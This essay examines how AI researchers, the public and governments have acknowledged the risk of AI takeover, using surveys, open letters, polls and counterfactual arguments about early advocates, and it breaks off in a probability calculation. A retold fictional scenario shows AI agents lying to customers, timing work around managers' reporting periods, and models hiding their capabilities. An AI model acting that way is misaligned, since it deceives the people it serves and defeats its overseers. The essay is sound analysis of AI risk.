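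The 18% is a poor measure of what the field thought. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people at two Oxford conferences on general-purpose AI, who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24%. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors put it at 8%, and members of a Greek AI association put it at 6%. The conference attendees knew Müller and Bostrom, their hosts, and 65% replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association's members. Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked AI in the 1960s, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". For mainstream researchers, 8% is the better figure, though it is based on only 29 people.

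Etzioni had complained in Phoenix that Bostrom's talk contained no data. Later in 2016, he asked 193 fellows of AAAI, mostly senior researchers, when they thought we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it to take more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never". *MIT Technology Review* published the results under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*.

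But Etzioni had not asked anyone whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed this out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, their reply in the same magazine. They also noted that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. They were right on both points. Someone who expects superintelligence in forty years can still think it the greatest danger of the century. Etzioni's poll is better evidence of whether researchers expected superintelligence at all, and three quarters of the senior researchers who replied thought it would arrive eventually.

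Also in 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Grace's team used the same five outcomes but asked about a more capable machine, one that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. About half wanted society to give safety research more priority.

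A 2019 follow-up with people from the 2016 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found no growing alarm. The forecast date for a 50% chance of such machines had moved from 2062 to 2076, and respondents seemed optimistic about what AI would do for humanity.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace's group repeated its survey in 2022 with authors from the same two conferences. About 17% of those asked replied, 738 people in all, and the median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was again 5%. In October 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published in any of six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, or 15%. The group paid them $50 each and kept the invitation vague so that people's feelings about the risk would not affect whether they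 replied.

In 2023 the respondents gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes and also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of machines that outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
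| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question comes closest to takeover, and it received the highest estimates. Logically, they should have been no higher than those for the second question, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Each person saw only one of these questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The wording probably made the outcome seem more likely by giving respondents a specific story to imagine. If a few words can double the median, many respondents probably had no settled estimate before the survey.

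Other answers show that researchers accepted some parts of the argument for takeover more than others. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to gain power, which the argument requires, was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. But 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI would follow people's instructions to the letter, even where they had meant something else. While 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, which is close to the position McCarthy took in 1972.

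The survey also included a version of Good's intelligence explosion argument, that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could speed up more than tenfold in under five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher surveyed thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

Researchers' expectations about timing changed much more than their estimates of the danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the forecast date for machines that outdo people at every task moved up from 2060 to 2047. The median probabilities of disaster did not change.

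### Why the figures are hard to compare

Extinction, an "extremely bad" outcome and loss of control are different events. Terrorists might use an obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone, which would be extinction without takeover. The machines in Williamson's story take over but keep everybody alive. Even a lasting loss of control might not be a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. A researcher might therefore give extinction a higher or lower probability than takeover.

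The median and mean of the same answers can also be quite different. Suppose ten researchers give these chances of an extremely bad outcome: 0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 70%. The median, the middle of the ranked answers, is 5%. The mean is 14%, and two people account for 100 of the 140 points in the total. If the most worried person answered 20% instead of 70%, the mean would fall to 9% and the median would stay at 5%.

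The actual results changed in a similar way between 2022 and 2023. The mean estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The share giving at least 10% also fell, from 48% to 38%, so the most worried respondents weren't the only ones who lowered their estimates.

A third difficulty is that people who care about the risk may reply to surveys more often. Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had challenged Bostrom in Phoenix, received a survey invitation in 2023, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He thought asking about extinction in this way promoted the idea that AI was an existential threat.

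Grace answered such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit in disgust at the questions about extinction. Only about one in ten respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most importantly, those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and gave higher medians, so correcting for their lower response rate would, if anything, raise the results.

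This is a good defence of the sample, and it suggests that committed worriers are unlikely to have produced the 5%. But it also weakens the case that the 5% is a belief. One of the options that counted as thinking "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this", and a person who chose it and then gave a 5% chance of human extinction was probably guessing. Grace and colleagues mention another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when respondents first saw the odds of other unlikely events. A small round number like 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", which is the second degree of seriousness rather than the third.

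### What researchers said in 2025 and 2026

A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team reported that the answers did not support the view that the field is preoccupied with extinction. AI Impacts, which ran a rival survey, pointed out that only 4% of the people contacted had replied, compared with 15% for its own.

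Both surveys can be right, because someone may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about something that is already happening. Even in Grace's survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dictators using AI to control people. The UCL question measures what is on researchers' minds, and most of them were not thinking of takeover.

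Concern seems to have grown since then, especially among people close to the most advanced systems. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers from companies and universities named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make it possible to slow down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

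Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace's group asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the change is large. For researchers, wanting to slow their own field is also closer to a sacrifice than estimating the risk as a percentage, although answering a survey doesn't require them to give anything up.

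The remaining disagreement is mostly about the future. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down the arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular interview show. It found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides seldom disagreed about what AI could do at present or whether extinction would be bad. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Wiener had raised much the same question about time in 1960. Yann LeCun, for example, argued that each breakthrough brings countermeasures and that no one would keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, argued that there is no second chance with an existential risk. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field.

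### Are researchers more worried than in 1972?

About half of those who answered Michie's 1972 question on takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. How this compares with the 2023 survey depends on what probability "substantial" means. If it means at least 10%, the 2023 share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, which is roughly the same as in 1972. If it means at least 25%, only one in ten respondents to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes gave a probability that high, and researchers had become much less concerned.

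We can't tell from these results whether belief rose or fell over the fifty years, because Michie asked about "takeover" and Grace about extinction or disempowerment. His sample was also small and perhaps hand-picked, whereas her group wrote to nearly everyone it could find. Opinion may also have shifted in between. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of the 123 people who voted thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, which gave them little reason to fear takeover.

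A sizeable share of the AI researchers Michie polled already took the danger seriously, at least when asked, so researchers did not first learn of it from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But far more of them are now on record as worried. In 2023 more than a thousand gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, many times the number of people Michie polled. The field had grown so much that even an unchanged share of worried researchers would provide enough people for organisations, conferences and long lists of signatures.

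### From celebrity warnings to open letters

Prominent people began to warn the public about superintelligence in 2014. In May, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Bostrom's book came out that summer. In October Musk compared AI research to "summoning the demon", and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote that he did not understand "why some people are not concerned". Of these people, only Russell was an AI researcher.

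Many researchers did sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that same month, but it was much milder. The signers asked for research to make sure that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and the letter did not mention extinction or takeover. The mild wording made it easy to sign, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer feared takeover.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a blunter, one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Several hundred researchers and developers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control was among the concerns that led them to sign. Their signatures showed that it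 wasn't only outsiders who took the idea seriously, but the statement did not commit them to anything. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months, and none of the leading laboratories did.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Hinton and Bengio signed, along with tens of thousands of others, including people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but they did not sign this one, which would have banned what their companies were trying to build.

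Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. A former colleague at Anthropic then said there was more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Other researchers backed the warning, including Paul Christiano, who has worked on controlling AI for more than a decade and saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Later that month a group of pioneers and executives warned of an "intelligence explosion" (Olson, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, 2026), a phrase Good had used in 1965.

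Coxon's resignation is the clearest case of the fourth degree among these warnings, because he gave up a job at one of the leading companies. His colleague risked less by publicly embarrassing an employer, though Anthropic's own chief executive has given similar odds of a catastrophe.

### What the public says when asked, and when not

In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines might one day threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth asked again in early 2023, the figure was 55%.

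In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Going by these polls, the American public now appears far more pessimistic than AI researchers were in 2023.

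Most of these people probably don't live as though they expect the end of the world, and it is easy to answer "somewhat likely" without much conviction. In the YouGov poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Lee found a similar mix of enthusiasm and unease in 1963.

People mention takeover much less often when nobody suggests it. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether AI made them feel more excited or more concerned, then asked the 37% who were more concerned to explain why in their own words. Of these, 19% mentioned lost jobs, 16% surveillance, hacking or privacy, and 8% AI becoming too powerful or outsmarting people. That 8% is about 3% of all adults. This was a year before ChatGPT came out, and the share would probably be higher today. But jobs still seem to come first. A September 2026 poll described in CBS News' *Will AI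 harm humans?* (2026) found people hopeful about scientific advances and worried that AI would take jobs.

Support for slowing AI down is broader than any of this suggests. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The lowest and highest figures both come from September, and most of the gap may be due to wording. Quinnipiac University asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% agreed. The CBS poll left out that condition, and 55% agreed.

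Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every poll that reported results by party, but in three of those four polls a majority of Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. None of the five questions mentioned takeover, so voters who want AI to slow down may be thinking of job losses, their children's homework or electricity bills.

The same caution applies to a survey of American national security professionals that the Future of Life Institute supported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to lead the world in AI. A catastrophe could be an engineered disease or an accidental war as well as a takeover. Still, the respondents included retired senior officers and former under secretaries, whose concern is hard to dismiss as science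 fiction.

### Heads of government in 2026

On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He rejected a recent call from Amodei and other industry leaders for a slower pace because "whoever wins AI, wins". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

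This was a fairly small change in Trump's position. He dropped the claim that there was nothing to worry about, but in both months he was willing to accept some precautions as long as the country kept its lead. Hendrix quotes him telling reporters in September that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that". On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

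Between these remarks, on 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). A task force is slightly more than talk, because it has a leader and people assigned to the work. The government would be making a real sacrifice only if the task force led it to delay or forbid something it wanted.

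Trump and President Xi Jinping of China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

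Wiener, who worried most about learning machines in charge of nuclear weapons, would have welcomed the phrase "human control". But an unwritten agreement is easy to deny later, and neither country has given up a weapon or a project because of this one. The two governments had taken a more practical step after an earlier summit in September, when the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A working channel could matter in an emergency, and both countries would give up far less to maintain one than to slow down together. When American companies proposed a slowdown that September, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

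On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres cannot compel any government to take part, so for now this too is only a request. Good once set a similar deadline of 1980, which seems to have been missed.

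## Would developers have acknowledged the risk without a few early advocates?

A few people did much to bring AI takeover to the attention of the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* months before he proposed OpenAI, and DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky had chosen other careers, somebody else might have done the same work a few years later, or the companies that build AI might have grown without their leaders asking whether people would keep control of it.

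### A history with the advocates removed

In October 2025 David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, published an alternative history in which nobody raises the risk of AI takeover until it is probably too late. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Neural networks still advance after 2012, but more slowly, because no company is aiming at general intelligence. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories develop language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT) while trying to improve machine translation. In 2021 cloud companies begin to sell the first large ones as a minor product called "Language Parroting Systems". The models answer customers, write emails and negotiate with suppliers. Nobody budgets for safety, because buyers can add a list of forbidden words.

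Then things go wrong in ordinary ways. A telecom company judges its automated agent by how many complaints it closes per minute, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. An agent running warehouse robots puts off repairs until just after its managers' reporting period ends. At a hospital chain, an agent meant to reduce nurses' questions writes discharge plans in jargon. The nurses copy the plans without fully understanding them, and patients die. The companies respond with dashboards and templates. Because breakdowns cost money, a few laboratories are paying by 2026 for research into why machines pursue the wrong objective.

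Each of these machines meets its target at the expense of what its owner wanted, as Wiener's bottle factory did. Someone who had read Wiener might wonder what such a machine would do if it were far more capable. In the story, this question first comes up in 2027, in the minutes of risk committees. By then the companies are using models much more advanced than today's for their own work, and have not noticed that some of these models are hiding what they can do. Safety looks urgent only in 2028, when machines already run much of logistics and finance.

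Manheim wrote that none of this is evidence, so the story is only as good as the causal claims behind it:

- some companies set out to build general intelligence, and worried about it, because the advocates had influenced their founders;
- engineers who don't think they are building a mind treat its failures as faults in a product;
- nobody else with enough standing would have raised the alarm;
- language models improve as they get bigger, whoever builds them, so somebody eventually notices.

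The claim about engineers is the most convincing. When readers challenged it, Manheim replied that engineers often solve problems without philosophy. If they think of their model as a parrot, they will treat its mistakes as an error rate to reduce and have no reason to ask what the model is trying to do. He added that intelligent people still argue this way after years of hearing the opposite view. The difference between companies whose founders feared takeover and those whose founders did not also supports him. Zuckerberg and Nadella had every chance to hear the warnings and were not worried, so they would hardly have been more worried without them.

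The claim that nobody else would have warned about the risk is much weaker, because Manheim assumed it. He specified at the start that Russell and Hinton were never worried, and that no one took general intelligence seriously outside science fiction. His scenario therefore removes the early advocates and also several people who might have replaced them. Even without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, Russell and Norvig would have raised the question in their 1995 textbook.

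Even in this story, developers start to ask about general capability in 2027, and a year later they think safety is urgent. Manheim was arguing that they would have acknowledged the risk, but only after building the machines, when doing so could no longer change much.

### Was the idea already common knowledge?

One reader of the story expected that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much like ours by 2025, though with different people running different companies and progress perhaps six months to a year behind. The reader thought the ideas were already everywhere. Introductory philosophy courses covered thinking machines, and a huge audience had watched IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Technical people knew Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Moravec and the inventor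 Ray Kurzweil had used such trends to predict when computers would overtake people, and films had shown what might happen next. Once neural networks began to work, ambitious engineers would have wanted to see how far they could take them.

This is a good reason to think that somebody would have tried to build very capable AI, but a weaker reason to think that they would have worried about it. Kurzweil looked forward to superhuman machines, and Moravec was content for them to replace us. A developer who learned about the future from them would have been impatient for it to arrive. The reader allowed for this and expected less attention to doom and less work on alignment in such a world. So the reader and Manheim disagreed mostly about the technology, and much less about how few people would have feared it.

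Manheim answered that, despite the films, a machine rebellion would have remained a science-fiction theme, like settling Mars, without decades of discussion about how it might really happen. Press coverage partly supports him, since mentions of losing control in *The New York Times* rose decades after the best-known films, once scientists were discussing the danger in public. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, recalls in the podcast episode *The Scouts* that in 2015 people outside the research community, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, were expressing concern, while those inside it either weren't thinking about it or felt threatened. Tegmark organised a meeting to bring the two groups together, so he has some reason to remember them as far apart, but Conitzer saw much the same at Bostrom's talk in Phoenix a year later.

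The strongest evidence against Manheim is that people often had the idea without the advocates' help. Wiener, Williamson, McCarthy and Fredkin had each arrived at some version of it by the end of the 1970s. Clever people seem to reach it fairly easily when they think about capable machines for long enough, but in most of these cases the idea went no further. The advocates kept working on it for fifteen years, found money for it and presented it to people who were about to start companies.

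Nobody can say how many others would have done that. Another reader of Manheim's story pointed out that anyone able to discover the danger alone had probably already learned of it from Yudkowsky's writing, directly or through others. People who already know the argument can't show whether they would have found it themselves, so the advocates' early success left little evidence about whether they were needed.

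The same reader suggested another route. A company selling AI companions might have scaled up its chatbot until it behaved like a modern language model. Some users might then have killed themselves, and politicians would have asked whether such programs shared human values. The reader soon dropped the suggestion after seeing how little anyone did about Meta's chatbots. Such a scandal would also most likely have led to consumer safety rules, which can be strict without anyone considering whether machines might take control.

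### Can capable machines persuade people by themselves?

Some people think the advocates' arguments mattered little, and that researchers took the danger seriously when they saw impressive machines. One forum writer wrote that famous AI scientists had known the arguments for years, and that OpenAI changed their minds by confronting them with its models. If this is right, any company that built the same models would have caused the same alarm.

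Hinton and Bengio are the best-known examples. The University of Toronto's *A&S Alum and Profs highlighted by Time Magazine's Most Influential People* reports that Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI. That spring, he said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. Bengio also said that recent models had made him greatly shorten his estimate. Both changed their minds because the machines had become better at language than they expected, not because they had come across a new argument. Both later signed that year's statement on extinction.

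But these cases do not show how seeing capable machines would affect someone who had never heard the argument. Bengio already thought the worry was valid, and both men had signed the mild open letter of January 2015. They already had an explanation of why more capable machines might be dangerous when the machines improved, and the new models removed their main reason for setting the worry aside. A scientist without that explanation might have concluded from the same models only that the field was doing very well.

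Some people saw impressive machines, heard the risk explained, and were still not persuaded. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning. He knew the technology as well as they did and had heard the same warnings. In June 2023, Fortune reported that he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun worked for Meta, which had commercial reasons to agree with him, but he had been saying similar things for years. Researchers as a group did not become more afraid either. Their median estimate of disaster in Grace's surveys was the same before and after ChatGPT came out.

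People outside the field reacted more strongly. The same Fortune article reported that almost half of chief executives feared AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. Few of them are likely to have followed the debates on LessWrong. They had probably tried ChatGPT, but they had also seen two weeks of headlines about a statement on extinction signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, so we can't tell which had frightened them.

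The resignation of Jacob Coxon from Anthropic in September 2026 raises the same difficulty. Most reports described a programmer who became alarmed after reconsidering what he was building. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades promoting general intelligence, disputed this account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he worked at either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that he belonged to an organised network that helped to publicise his exit. Goertzel is hostile to that network, but he accepted that Coxon's fear was sincere. Coxon also left two months before he would have received his shares, which suggests that he was not simply seeking attention. But if Goertzel is right about the order of events, Coxon too had accepted the argument before he joined the companies and did not get it from working on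 their systems.

Impressive machines can make people uneasy without much help from advocates. In 1963, when no one was campaigning about takeover, Lee found that many Americans were uneasy about machines that think. Selman attributed the growing concern among AI researchers by about 2014 to machines that were starting to see and hear. We can't tell from either example how many people would have gone on to worry specifically about control.

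### Did the advocates also speed AI up?

The people who did most to warn about superintelligence also made others want to build it. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else (quoted in Smoking Robot, *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reports that Altman also suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. A hostile review of Yudkowsky's book in the New Statesman (2025) repeats the Nobel remark without the word "might".

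Yudkowsky probably didn't welcome the praise, since he believed that OpenAI was helping to bring about the end of the world. That belief gave Altman a motive to exaggerate, because if Yudkowsky had helped to start the company, he shared the responsibility for it. In December 2022, Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever having met Altman, so any influence must have come mainly through his writing and the people who read it.

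The part about DeepMind is the best supported. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel, their first funder. But Hassabis had been trying for a year to reach Thiel, so he might have found another way to meet him, or another investor. The evidence for the OpenAI part is little more than Altman's own word. He should know why he started it, but the reason he gave Musk in 2015 was that someone other than Google should develop AI first. Articles that repeat the phrase about the "critical" decision add no evidence, because they all rely on Altman.

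Some of the movement's own members believed it had done harm in this way. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023), whose organisation also runs LessWrong, explained why they were closing a shared workspace in Berkeley for people who worked on AI risk. Oliver Habryka wrote that ideas about alignment and the communities around them had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain. In an earlier message he had complained that learning about the danger mostly made people excited about AGI and keen to build it, and seldom made them hesitate.

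Habryka and Pace had less reason than Altman to say this, as it reflected badly on their own work. They also acted on it by closing an office that several hundred people had used and that cost about $70,000 a month in rent. Their motives were mixed, because the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had shaken their trust in the whole community. Still, they gave up the office partly because it might speed up AI, and the AI companies have seldom made that kind of sacrifice.

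Readers of their announcement pressed them for details. One agreed that the claim was certainly true of Anthropic but wanted more evidence about OpenAI. The reader observed that the founders could have talked at conferences the movement organised without OpenAI having been impossible without them. Another reader listed people who would have been working on AI anyway, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Sutskever and Hassabis. This is a strong objection to any claim that the technology depended on the advocates, but a weaker one to the claim that they influenced what those people thought they were building.

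Habryka also guessed that the safety community had removed an obstacle to selling language models. Companies ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop this method because they wanted machines to learn what people value, and it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. In Manheim's story, companies mostly skip this training because it is expensive, and their models remain blunt and awkward for years. Habryka and Manheim wanted different things from the advocates, but they agree that concern about safety led to a better product sooner.

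Three people estimated how much the advocates sped up AI. Their estimates vary a lot, and none of them had a way to measure it. The reader who expected a world much like ours thought AI would have been delayed by six months to a year without the advocates. In the discussion of the Berkeley office, one person thought they had sped AI up by about five years and was "very angry" about it. Another put the chance that they had sped it up by more than ten years at only about 3%.

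The writer who made the most careful of these arguments thought that, even if the advocates made companies pursue general intelligence ten years early, a world without them would reach AGI less than four years after ours. People in that world would still buy video games, so chipmakers would still improve the graphics processors that neural networks run on. Experiments with large models would get cheaper each year, and more people could afford to try one. When someone finally did, the hardware would be ten years better, and the field could catch up quickly.

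Manheim's story is similar. His developers are about three years behind the real ones in 2025 and have nearly caught up by 2028. If this is right, the advocates started a long period of concern about the risk while speeding up AI development by a fairly short time. The argument assumes that progress came mostly from cheaper computing, and less from ideas that had to be developed one after another. Such ideas take time whatever the hardware, so if they mattered more, the delay without the advocates would have been longer. Manheim himself warned against treating technology as inevitable, and pointed out that engineers largely neglected solar power for about two decades when there was little demand for it.

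Commentators who agree that the advocates were influential may still disagree about whether their influence was good. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), a post on an economics blog, quoted Habryka's message and called the movement's influence "truly remarkable", but differed from Habryka on whether it was good. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) was harsher, charging that some of those who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions. That criticism is fair to company founders who do both, but less fair to Yudkowsky, who asked everyone to stop.

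The advocates could spread interest in AI without spreading concern, as they did with Thiel. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, spoke at its conference and invested in DeepMind. He has since said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", according to the New Statesman. Few people can have had more contact with the early advocates, but he seems to have taken from them the belief that AI would be important, rather than their concern about it.

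### What chief executives would otherwise have said

People who defend the advocates' record often point to what the heads of AI companies now say. It is very strange for the head of a leading company to announce that its product might kill everyone, and tobacco and oil executives did not volunteer such warnings. One forum writer argued that without the advocates, the leading developers would have been companies like Meta, Nvidia and Google's original AI team, and their executives would have told the public that the risk was science fiction. Campaigners who want AI stopped regularly quote the warnings that AI executives have given, so they benefit from the companies they oppose.

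Others doubted that the executives' help was so valuable. If the companies had denied the danger, the public could still have listened to distinguished scientists who said it was real, as it has on other subjects. A second objection was that campaigners are comparing the executives with the wrong alternative. Someone who thinks Altman is privately more worried than he sounds will compare him with an Altman who speaks plainly, not with a head of Nvidia who sees no problem. By that standard, his mixed messages do harm because they let people believe whichever message they prefer.

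Altman's messages have been mixed. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), that he worried more about AI accidentally influencing what people believe than about it deliberately taking over. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that thirteen months later Altman and Brockman asked the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards in place before each further step. Altman had known since at least 2015 of the argument that AI might take over, so he did not need an advocate to explain it in 2026. More capable machines or political pressure on his company may have changed his mind. An agreement that binds every laboratory would also put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage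 than slowing down alone.

If the heads of Meta or Nvidia had been in Altman's place, they might eventually have made a similar proposal. But they would have had to come to the idea of takeover late, while running a business that depended on it being false.

### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers helps show where these people disagree. Let *a* be the chance that early advocates convince some developers, *b* the chance that those developers later lead the field, and *c* the chance that seeing capable machines convinces the field's leaders without any advocates. The leaders acknowledge the risk if the first two events both happen or if the third does.

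The advocates' route works with chance *ab*, so it fails with chance 1 − *ab*. The other route fails with chance 1 − *c*. If the two are independent, both fail with chance (1 − *ab*)(1 − *c*), and the chance of acknowledgement is

1 − (1 − *ab*)(1 − *c*).

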